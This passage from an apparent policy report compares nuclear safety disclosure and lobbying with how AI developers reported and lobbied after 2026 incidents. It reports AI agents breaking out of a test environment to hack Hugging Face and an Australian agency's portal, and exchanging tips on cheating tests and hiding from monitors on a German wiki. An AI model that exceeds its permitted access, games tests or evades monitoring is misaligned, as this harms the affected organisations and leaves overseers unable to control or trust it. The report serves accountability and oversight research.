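OpenAI had much less choice about when the Hugging Face attack became public, because Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. That was six days after the attack ended. OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role later that month, so it does not seem to have kept quiet for long after the detection.

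OpenAI also published far more about the breach than it did about Medicare. In August it issued a technical report and let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigate separately. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave them a few days in its offices and let them examine roughly the week of the breach. They could not examine a related compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which continued after that week. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that such groups depend on the developer's goodwill for future access. The METR report is still stronger evidence than OpenAI's account alone because outsiders examined the records, although OpenAI chose which records they could see.

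The contrast with Medicare is consistent with a company that explains itself only when it has to, but also with one acting in good faith. When OpenAI published its technical report, its staff had already documented the Medicare breach, yet it had told Australia nothing. But the attack on Hugging Face was much more serious, which would be a good reason to investigate it first and write more about it. OpenAI calls it the most severe case it has found, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*.

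### The German wiki

The best evidence that a developer knew about an incident and didn't disclose it comes from a less damaging case. For about two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a nearly dormant German site about programming, to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors. They made more than 15,000 edits. Nightingale, an independent research group, found that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI's web addresses viewed the site. It concluded that employees had probably noticed the agents and shut them down.

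OpenAI said nothing publicly about the incident until Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed anyone but did not address the claim about executives. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged the incident on 5 September and called for more transparency. It did not say when it had found out about the incident.

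In its defence, OpenAI said that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed and that the industry had no standard for reporting them. It promised to publish a reporting framework within weeks, according to MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026). The industry does lack a standard, which could explain why OpenAI did not announce edits to an obscure website. That is a weaker excuse for not answering two members of Congress, who asked after the Hugging Face attack whether OpenAI knew of similar cases. One of them says that it refused to answer.

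### What the developers had to lose

OpenAI has a commercial interest in Australia. It launched a national programme there in December 2025 (OpenAI (2025)) to work with local partners on computing infrastructure, and it is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust*. News that its model had broken into a health agency could reduce its political support. But staying silent also put that support at risk, and when the story came out, the delay became a large part of the scandal.

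Fear of downtime was a smaller part of the motive than in the nuclear cases. Staff at Kori hid a blackout from a regulator that could keep the reactor shut, and later did. No Australian agency could have stopped OpenAI's training runs in the United States. OpenAI had more reason to fear lost customers, new rules, and awkward questions before it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It emailed Services Australia a week later. That date alone proves very little, and OpenAI had publicly warned of Astra's hacking abilities in August, which suggests it wasn't trying to avoid the subject before the launch.

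Anthropic published its three cases itself. Anadolu Agency reported that the earliest dated from April, and the company seems to have found them when it searched its records after the attack on Hugging Face. By then journalists and customers had reason to ask every developer about its tests, so disclosing the cases early probably did Anthropic less harm than later exposure would have. The company was also preparing to sell shares, and investors can sue over hidden problems. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that it disclosed a fourth case in September. Google confirmed the Gemini case only after a press report. It may have preferred silence or thought the matter too minor to announce.

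No public document shows anyone at these developers weighing lost revenue against telling the truth, whereas the false statements to the NRC at Davis-Besse in effect did. The closest is the employees' account of the wiki incident. They describe pressure to keep quiet but do not say what the executives were trying to protect.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

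- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, where a catastrophe means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1bn of damage, in a single incident;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

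New York's RAISE Act largely uses this definition but sets a shorter deadline. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These include death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

| | California | New York | European Union |
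|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025; fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
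| Maximum penalty | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Models still in internal testing | Covered | Covered | Doubtful |

Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, developers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Nolan attributes the two-day and 15-day limits to Article 55 of the EU AI Act, but that article gives no number of days.

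The European rules are unclear about internal testing because the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A model that escapes from a closed test onto the internet fits neither description well. Under the code, however, developers should manage risks throughout a model's life, including before release.

The penalties differ in size. A $1m penalty equals about ten minutes of OpenAI's sales at its November rate, while a penalty of 3% of the $36bn it projected for 2026 would be about $1.1bn.

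### The laws applied to Hugging Face and Medicare

The attack on Hugging Face killed and injured nobody, and no public estimate puts the damage near $1bn, so in California only the clause about deception could require OpenAI to report the attack. OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment during a test of hacking ability, not of deception, and coordinated through a channel that the company had not approved. A prosecutor could argue that the agents deceived the developer to get round its controls. OpenAI could answer that exploiting a software flaw is not deception. If the clause applies, OpenAI had until about 4 August, 15 days after 20 July, to report. Outsiders can't easily check whether it did, because California exempts these reports from its public records law.

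The Medicare breach fits the Californian definition even less well. The model bypassed the controls of an Australian agency, not those of its developer, and nobody was hurt. If California's law had applied, the report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia. New York's deadline would have been 15 August if its law had been in force and had covered the case.

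If Europe's five-day limit applied, it would have expired around 25 July for Hugging Face and on 17 August for Medicare. It applies only if the incident caused a type of serious harm listed in the Act. In both cases the main model was for internal use only, and in the Medicare case the affected agency was in Australia. The Commission also could not yet impose fines in July. OpenAI still reported the wiki incident to the Commission, which would not say when the report had arrived. The company may have thought the law covered the incident, or reported voluntarily to be safe.

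None of the three laws would have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face or Services Australia. Each requires a report to a government office, which may be on a different continent from the people whose computers the model entered. Other laws require companies to notify people whose personal data has leaked, but OpenAI found no evidence of such a leak at the Medicare portal.

Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. California's first major enforcement action is consistent with that view. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over unsafe testing, relying on the state's unfair-competition law and an alleged continuing danger to the public, according to the Russian edition of Inc. magazine. Bonta cites at least 80 incidents and accuses the company of misleading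 consumers about how reliable its technology is. OpenAI denies that it systematically neglected safety and says the suit singles it out for a problem that all large developers share.

The Australian government plans AI safety legislation in 2027 that could require developers to report security breaches within 72 hours, according to Kommersant's *OpenAI извинилась за взлом сайтов правительства Австралии* (2026). Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

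### The incidents that nobody has dated

The eight incidents in the first table are a small and unusual sample. The Californian suit alone involves at least 80 incidents, most previously unknown to the public. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations and is still searching about 50 petabytes of data, which it expects to take months, according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*. Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Scoop*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in late September. Many of these may be trivial, so that number does not measure how much developers have hidden.

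OpenAI accounts for six of the eight rows. This may be because its models behave worse or are less well contained than its competitors' models. But OpenAI has also searched its records back to November 2025, and reporters have watched it closely since July. A developer that has published no such search may have had fewer incidents or may not have looked for them.

A search that finds nothing is informative only if it was thorough. Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian inquiry that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites. Suppose there had been three such breaches. A search with a 10% chance of catching each one would miss all three 73% of the time, while a search with a 90% chance would miss all three 0.1% of the time. Outsiders do not know how likely Anthropic's search was to catch a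 breach.

The timing figures are also biased low, because they leave out disclosures that have not happened yet. If developers disclose half of their incidents after 30 days and the rest after 150, a researcher who looks at September's incidents on 30 October will find only the half disclosed quickly, and may conclude that developers have become more open. Manifold's median of 70 days is therefore probably too low for the period it covers.

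Disclosure sometimes depends on people outside the developer. In early August OpenAI disclosed two incidents that had happened at outside testers, one at Britain's AI safety institute and the other at a company called Irregular. Irregular had invented a target for its test, but the name matched a real web domain. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, so the model attacked a real website (Willison, 2026). In cases like this the tester may know before the developer does. The affected organisation may also decide whether the public hears, since OpenAI generally withholds the names of those it notifies when they need protection. Withholding names is often sensible while a flaw is still unrepaired.

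A developer that searches its logs also takes a legal risk. Bonta's case against OpenAI draws on the company's notices to dozens of organisations about its agents' intrusions. If OpenAI had not searched its logs, it would not have known whom to notify, and the state would have had less to include in its complaint.

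## Lobbying over safety rules in nuclear power and AI

Postponing a check or delaying a report spares a firm one interruption, while persuading a government to drop a rule may spare the firm and its competitors an interruption every year. Lobbying is also legal and partly public, so outsiders can compare what firms asked for with what they stood to lose.

### Why owners lobby

If a new rule added ten days a year to every reactor's outages, the owner of one reactor would lose $8m a year at the illustrative margin of $0.8m a day. Over the 20 years left on a licence, at 8% interest, that is equivalent to losing about $79m today. The owners of all 94 or so American reactors would together lose roughly $750m a year. If the reduction in risk were worth twice that to the public, each of the country's 130 million or so households would gain less than $12 a year. Owners will therefore pay lobbyists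 to oppose the rule, while very few people will write to Congress to support it.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups organise more easily than large ones. Each member of a small group gets a big share of whatever the group wins, and the others notice if someone doesn't contribute. George Stigler applied this to regulation in 1971. He expected a compact group of producers to beat poorly informed and unorganised consumers (ProMarket, 2021). He concluded that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it operates mainly for their benefit.

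Another ProMarket essay lists five weaknesses in Stigler's article, the first being that this conclusion goes too far. American nuclear regulation after Three Mile Island is a good counterexample. By Rust and Rothwell's estimate, the regulation eliminated over 90% of the profits owners could expect from running their existing plants.

An owner's reasons for lobbying also depend on what else it could do with its assets. Economists call an asset specific if it would lose most of its value in any other use. Suppose a haulage firm owns $500m of trucks that it could sell elsewhere for $450m. A bad rule can cost the firm at most $50m, because it can sell the trucks and leave. A reactor has no other use, so if it would earn its owner $500m over its remaining life, a rule could cost the owner all $500m before the owner would close the reactor. James Alt and colleagues found in a 1999 study of Norwegian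 firms that those with more specific assets lobbied more for subsidies.

AI chips are easier to put to other uses than reactors, since a developer barred from training a new model can still use its chips to serve customers. A shortage of electricity for data centres would hurt the developer more, because the chips need power for either use. A finished model is more like a reactor, because if a government forbids its release, the developer can do little with it except use it for research. We should therefore expect developers to lobby hardest over electricity and rules that could block a release, and less over rules that only require them to publish information.

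### When a firm wants stricter rules

Firms sometimes ask for rules that cost them money. Stigler thought they could use regulation to keep competitors out, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in a retrospective on his article. Sam Peltzman gives later examples in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and many small banks closed after Congress tightened banking rules in 2010. In AI, a rule that cost every developer $20m a year would take 0.06% of the $36bn in revenue that OpenAI projected for 2026, but 20% of the revenue of a start-up with sales of $100m.

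A firm may also want rules that restore public trust or restrain careless competitors. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident, to inspect one another's plants.

The losses from delay can give an AI developer a reason to support a safety rule. A developer that tests for two extra weeks on its own loses two weeks of its lead, as well as the revenue the new model would have earned in that time. It keeps its lead if a law makes every developer do the same. A developer can therefore sincerely support a legal requirement that it would refuse to adopt alone, though it would have some reason to oppose the law if it expected foreign competitors to ignore it.

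### What the Fukushima inquiry found

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission to investigate the Fukushima accident. The commission interviewed more than 1,100 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and concluded that the nuclear industry had captured its regulators. Much of the lobbying went through the utilities' trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies.

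The commission found that operators and regulators both wanted to avoid shutting down existing reactors over safety problems and to avoid strengthening the case of opponents who were suing to close them. Both had told the public that the plants were safe, and a stricter standard would have implied that the plants weren't safe enough. Operators and regulators therefore avoided, weakened or postponed rules that threatened continued operation.

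In the early 1990s, Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission considered whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electric power. It asked the utilities to draft the reasons why this was unnecessary. The commission left its guideline unchanged, and in 2011 a long loss of power led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. Regulators had also tightened their earthquake guidelines in 2006 and asked owners to recheck existing plants. TEPCO, the plant's owner, was due to finish rechecking Fukushima Daiichi by June 2009 but had privately postponed this to January 2016.

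TEPCO knew what a long shutdown cost. It had stopped all 17 of its reactors after the falsification scandal, and a 2007 earthquake shut the seven at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, some of them for years. According to the rival prediction, this experience should have made the company more careful about accidents. But a stricter rule threatened to stop its reactors soon and with near certainty, whereas a giant tsunami seemed unlikely in any given year. The decision rule for postponing a check predicts the same choice. By May 2012, all of Japan's reactors had stopped.

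The commission's chairman also blamed deference to authority and reluctance to question a group's decisions, which he considered typical of Japanese culture. The refits themselves would also have cost money, even during planned outages. But the commission could demand documents and question executives under parliament's authority, so its finding about shutdowns is better evidence of motive than anything available on lobbying by AI developers.

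### The NRC's new mandate

Congress began to change the NRC's mandate before President Trump returned to office. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the agency to revise its mission statement so that it would license reactors efficiently and not limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Executive Order 14300, which Trump signed in May 2025, is much more forceful. It criticises the NRC for trying to protect Americans from very remote risks without considering the harm that caution does. It calls for a "wholesale revision" of the agency's regulations, as The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes. It also gives the agency at most 18 months to decide on new reactors and 12 months to decide on keeping old ones running. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* says the order directs the agency to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power.

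Most of the resulting rules appeared in the second half of 2026. One licensing proposal is 553 pages long (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). In September the NRC proposed cutting requirements it considers outdated and giving owners more flexibility, including at existing plants (Newsroom America). In October it finalised a rule that lets companies reuse safety evidence from demonstration reactors already authorised by the energy or defence departments. The NRC says this will make its reviews more efficient.

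Supporters of the October rule called traditional licensing slow and expensive. They included the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and two small-reactor developers, Valar Atomics and Deep Fission, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Opponents included the Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy bodies in Oregon and New York. Critics worried that secrecy would hide some of the evidence from civilian reviewers and that military and research projects accept different levels of risk. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and it added a statement to the rule that safety standards had not changed.

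At 8% interest, a company that has spent $10bn on an unopened reactor pays $800m a year, or $2.2m a day. That is nearly three times the daily margin in the earlier example. But a company waiting for permission to build has not yet spent most of that money. Its main loss is that it starts selling power later, so the benefit of an 18-month limit depends on how much the company has already committed.

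The new deadlines for licensing hearings do not apply to enforcement cases, according to The National Law Review, so they do not change the NRC's power to stop a plant. The NRC also dropped a proposal to restrict which non-lawyers could represent objectors.

A rule published in November narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. The committee would no longer automatically review applications to renew a reactor's licence or conduct its three-yearly review of the NRC's safety research, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections. The NRC estimates annual savings of $390,058 at a 7% discount rate, about what one reactor earns in half a day. Because the savings are so small, the case for the change rests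 on faster decisions and better use of the experts' time, the benefits the NRC's chairman cites. The committee's chairman also endorsed the change.

The deadlines also put pressure on the regulator, which is losing staff. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the agency had lost its most experienced people, FedScoop reports. Senators at the same hearing worried about skipped steps. Benson found that reactors with longer licensing reviews later reported fewer incidents, which is a reason to take that worry seriously but does not prove that long reviews make plants safer.

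Critics of the AI industry, including the research group AI Now Institute in *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), argue that AI companies' demand for power is driving these changes. The executive order lends the claim some support by naming AI among the industries that nuclear power could supply. AI companies also have money at stake. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 and now plans to restart. But Congress passed the ADVANCE Act by large majorities before most of the recent growth in AI, and the nuclear industry had complained for decades about slow licensing. AI demand has probably made the changes faster and broader, but it did not start the campaign for them.

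### The FirstEnergy bribery case

The best-known American case of criminal nuclear lobbying also involved Davis-Besse. FirstEnergy admitted in 2021 that it had paid about $60m to a group controlled by Larry Householder, the speaker of Ohio's House of Representatives. In return, he helped pass a law that gave over $1bn in subsidies to Davis-Besse and another plant, both owned by a FirstEnergy subsidiary. A jury convicted Householder in 2023. The case shows how much an owner may spend to keep unprofitable reactors open, but it concerned subsidies rather than safety rules and does not show whether FirstEnergy tried to weaken inspections in the same way.

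### California's SB 1047 and the European AI Act

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener on AI models that cost more than $100m to train. It would have required developers to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down completely, hire outside auditors and report incidents within 72 hours. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe.

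OpenAI opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote that it would slow progress and drive talent out of California, and that Congress should set such rules. Meta and Google also objected. Meta had a particular reason to object, because a developer cannot shut down copies of a model whose files anyone can download.

Anthropic first asked for amendments, objecting to a new state agency and to a provision that let the state sue a developer before its model had harmed anyone. Wiener removed the agency and narrowed the power to sue early, though the attorney general could still ask a court to act against an imminent danger. Anthropic then said that the bill's benefits "likely" outweighed its costs, but that the company wasn't certain of this. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it wrongly judged a model's danger by its size instead of its use.

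The power to sue early could have let the state stop a release. A developer that faces penalties only after a disaster decides for itself whether to launch. Anthropic argued that premature rules might require the wrong precautions, which is a reasonable concern in a young field, but its amendment also removed much of the state's power to interrupt the company's work.

OpenAI had lobbied over the European AI Act a year earlier. Time reported that the company had urged officials not to treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, which would have required extensive checks before sale. The final law placed lighter requirements on such models. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply, then withdrew the remark within days. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the voluntary code under the Act in 2025, while Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty.

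### Efforts to override state laws

In the United States, the main dispute since 2025 has been over who should make AI rules. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which large technology companies strongly backed (Minkin, *As Washington Debates Major Tech and AI Policy Changes*, 2025). In March 2025, OpenAI had asked the government for relief from state rules in return for cooperating with federal agencies. Anthropic's chief executive publicly opposed the ban. The Senate removed it from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. According to Transformer's *A deal not worth making* (October 2025), later attempts would probably need 60 votes in the Senate and would struggle to get them.

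President Trump signed an order in December 2025 that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, and California's law on frontier models took effect weeks later. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, overstates the order in *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by calling it a moratorium on AI regulation.

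The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version in December, without the ban and with maximum fines about a tenth as large. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for it.

The month before, a political group backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had begun attacking the bill's author, Alex Bores. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* reported that one of the group's committees had spent $118,350 against him, and that Governor Hochul was considering weakening the bill. The group's advertisements were about Bores's campaign for Congress, so their timing alone does not show that they influenced her.

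### What the companies spent

American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government.

| | 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3m | $6.0m | — |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6m | $5.3m | — |
| Microsoft | $10.1m | About $3m | — |
| Nvidia | $5.0m | $1.3m | $2.2m |
| Anthropic | $3.1m | $2.0m | $2.1m |
| OpenAI | $3.0m | $1.2m | $1.5m |

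*A dash marks a figure not given here.*

The figures come from federal filings as reported by Issue One, its later analysis *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). They are not exactly comparable, because Nvidia uses a different accounting method from OpenAI and Anthropic, and some tallies include affiliated companies. For example, Infobae's headline gives a total of $7.5m for the three companies, but their filings add up to $5.8m.

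Only part of this money went on lobbying over safety rules. Meta also lobbied on children's safety and privacy, and Nvidia on exports and 6G networks. Anthropic's topics included chip exports, children's safety and a bill that would make data centres pay their own electricity costs, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). OpenAI's topics included copyright, cybersecurity tests of frontier models, and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Such protection could help developers warn one another about dangerous behaviour. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that the filings do not show whether a company supported or opposed a given provision.

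Lobbying firms earned almost $130m from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Overriding state rules was a dominant subject that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Hill Watch Live* (2026). These sums are small next to the industry's revenue. In its record quarter for lobbying, Anthropic spent about as much as its sales brought in every 17 minutes at their third-quarter rate. A company could easily afford this even if it cared only slightly about the result, so lobbying totals are a poor measure of how much it fears delay.

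Election spending was larger and came from both sides. Leading the Future, the group backed by Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, wants light national rules, while Public First wants stricter regulation. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Public First's donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1m. Anthropic itself has given millions to an associated nonprofit, on condition that the money is not spent on elections.

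Public First says it spent more than $63m on the 2026 midterm elections, and Leading the Future spent at least $54m, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. They fought hardest over Bores, who lost his primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8m opposing him, and Public First spent $15m supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower total for the race, $21.3m, based on federal election records.

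Ten of the 17 candidates backed by Public First won, as did at least 41 of the 48 backed by Leading the Future. Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats. Sledge found that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Winning candidates also don't always do what donors want. Leading the Future spent over $2m on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules.

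Money is more effective at blocking a law than at passing one, because a bill has to pass both houses of Congress and survive a possible veto, and an opponent needs to win at only one stage. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. A new attempt to override state laws would probably need 60 votes too.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic supported

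OpenAI has also supported regulation. On 9 September 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. OpenAI and Anthropic backed two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow standards of conduct.

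| Measure | Main provisions | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 as introduced | No unreasonably dangerous releases; state can sue before harm; new agency | Opposed | Asked for changes |
| SB 1047 as amended | Same limit on releases; narrower power to sue early; no agency | Opposed | Thought benefits likely outweighed costs |
| Ten-year ban on state AI rules | States cannot regulate AI | Had asked for relief from state rules | Opposed |
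| California's 2025 transparency law | Published safety plans; incident reports | Wanted compliance with federal or European rules to count | Supported |
| New York's RAISE Act as signed | Published safety plans; incident reports | Supported | Supported |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Private certification; registered auditors | Supported | Supported |

Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405, as introduced, gave the state anything like the NRC's power to keep a reactor shut. SB 813 would also have given developers a defence against some lawsuits over harm caused by a model they chose to have certified. Developers' support therefore shows that they accept outside scrutiny, but not that they would accept a regulator able to stop a release.

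OpenAI's call for national rules was a larger concession, because it asked for compulsory duties. The call also served the company's own interests, since it needed to repair its reputation after a summer of incidents and had long preferred national rules to state ones. OpenAI made the call a day before it told Australia about the Medicare breach. No public evidence connects the two, but the company knew by then that more bad news might follow.

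### How well the cost of delay explains these positions

If developers mainly feared delay, they would resist provisions that could stop training or a release, and accept duties to publish information. OpenAI and Anthropic did roughly this. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and supported the RAISE Act once the ban on dangerous releases was gone. Anthropic was more favourable to SB 1047, but only after Wiener had limited the state's power to act early. However, developers may also prefer duties to publish information because they are cheap, so the pattern does not show whether the companies feared delay or simply disliked cost and liability.

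Fear of delay is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's complaints about California's transparency law, because publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents would hardly slow a launch. Concern about conflicting state laws explains them better, since OpenAI wanted compliance with one set of rules to count as compliance with all of them, and it preferred national legislation. But New York's law was similar to California's, so the two conflicted little by the end of 2025, and OpenAI has also supported bills in California.

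Conflicting state laws would burden developers much more if states could block releases. If each of 50 states independently had a 2% chance of blocking a model, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 64%. The developer could release the model only in the other states, but would lose customers in the state that blocked it. The argument about conflicting laws is therefore partly about delay, and it is strongest against bills like SB 1047.

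The argument about China is also about delay, but the loss is to the country instead of the firm. Leading the Future says that Bores's bill would limit America's ability to lead in AI. Companies that use this argument disagree about selling advanced chips to China, which they shouldn't if competition with China were their main concern. Anthropic has called for tighter controls on such sales, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, has opposed them. Both say that their policy would help America stay ahead. Nvidia's position matches its commercial interest, and Anthropic's costs it little because it doesn't sell chips. People at both companies may believe what they say, but a company's stated concern about China doesn't predict which rules it will support.

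The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is the best evidence that beliefs about risk affect how companies lobby. Both have committed to spending enormous sums on computing, sell similar products and would lose revenue if a government delayed their models. Yet Anthropic opposed the ban on state rules and supported California's transparency law before OpenAI accepted anything similar. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about safety. Opinions differ inside OpenAI as well. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25m to Leading the Future after employees strongly objected.

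David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to obtain rules that would hurt start-ups. But SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100m to train, and most of California's 2025 law applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500m. A company that wanted to burden small competitors would have opposed those thresholds. Anthropic may still gain if customers see it as the responsible developer, and strict rules would cost it less than they would cost a competitor that had spent less on safety.

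Beliefs about risk do not fully explain Anthropic's actions. It warned more about catastrophe than any other company, but it also dropped its pledge to pause and asked California not to sue before harm occurred. It gave reasons unrelated to protecting revenue for both decisions, but both made it less likely that it would have to stop.

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the company's models went offline while it negotiated, according to Axios. The government also delayed an OpenAI release. A month later, federal rules on releasing new models had become one of the main subjects of AI lobbying, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The cost-of-delay explanation predicts this shift. But the shutdown cannot explain why Anthropic's lobbying spending first rose, because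 the company had already spent about $1.6m between January and March, roughly 50% more than in its most expensive quarter of 2025.

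## Rules and contracts that make stopping and reporting less costly

An owner has reason to postpone a safety check when the lost output costs more than the risk, and to hide a fault when nobody is likely to find it. Laws, insurance policies and agreements between companies can change either decision by reducing the days of output lost to a check, making concealment easier to discover, raising the penalty, or making the owner pay for more of the harm to others. The nuclear industry has tried most of these arrangements since the 1950s, and AI developers began trying a few in the autumn of 2026.

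### Inspectors who work at the plant

The NRC began stationing inspectors at reactors in 1978 and extended the practice to every plant after Three Mile Island. These resident inspectors have offices on site, and NRC rules give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The rules also forbid plant staff from warning colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

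Resident inspectors make concealment harder without stopping the reactor. In the earlier example, if they raise the chance of discovery from one in ten to one in two, the penalty needed to deter an owner from hiding a fault falls from $144m to $16m.

Resident inspectors worked at Davis-Besse throughout the years when acid was eating through the reactor lid, but they could not examine the lid while the reactor was running, and they did not trace clues such as the fouled coolers to the hole. The NRC also moves each inspector after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the owner's staff, and each replacement has to learn the plant from the beginning.

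### Accident liability and pooled insurance

The Price-Anderson Act uses two layers of insurance to make reactor owners pay for some of the harm they cause to others. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) describes the rules at the time. Each owner bought $160m of private cover. If the damage exceeded that, the owners of all American reactors would pay up to $5m per reactor, regardless of whose plant had the accident. They owed nothing beyond a total of about $660m. By 2024 the private cover was $500m, the maximum shared payment was about $158m per reactor, and the total was about $16bn. No accident has yet triggered the shared payments.

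The private insurers charged up to 20% less or up to 30% more depending on a reactor's safety record. On an average premium of about $800,000 a year, the best record saved an owner about $400,000 compared with the worst. The reactor in the earlier example earns that margin in half a day, so the saving is too small to make an owner stop for a 20-day inspection.

The shared assessments gave owners even less reason to improve their own plants. Dubin and Rothwell modelled when an owner would install a safety system that the NRC required but had set no deadline for. They assumed that the system cost $17m at first, that half of this cost fell by 10% a year as other owners gained experience, and that the system would cut the yearly chance of an accident from 0.03% to 0.027%. With a $5m assessment, the owner waited 3.81 years. Raising the assessment to $65m shortened the wait only to 3.58 years,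 but a 30% discount on that $65m for owners who had installed the system shortened the wait to 1.65 years.

If 100 reactors each have a 0.03% chance of an accident in a year, the chance of an accident at any of them is about 3%. One owner's safety system hardly changes that, so it saves the owner only about $2,000 a year on average when the assessment after an accident is $65m. A 30% discount on the assessment is worth about $585,000 a year because it applies whichever reactor has the accident. Making owners pay more therefore does little for safety unless careful owners pay less than careless ones.

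### Insurance against long outages

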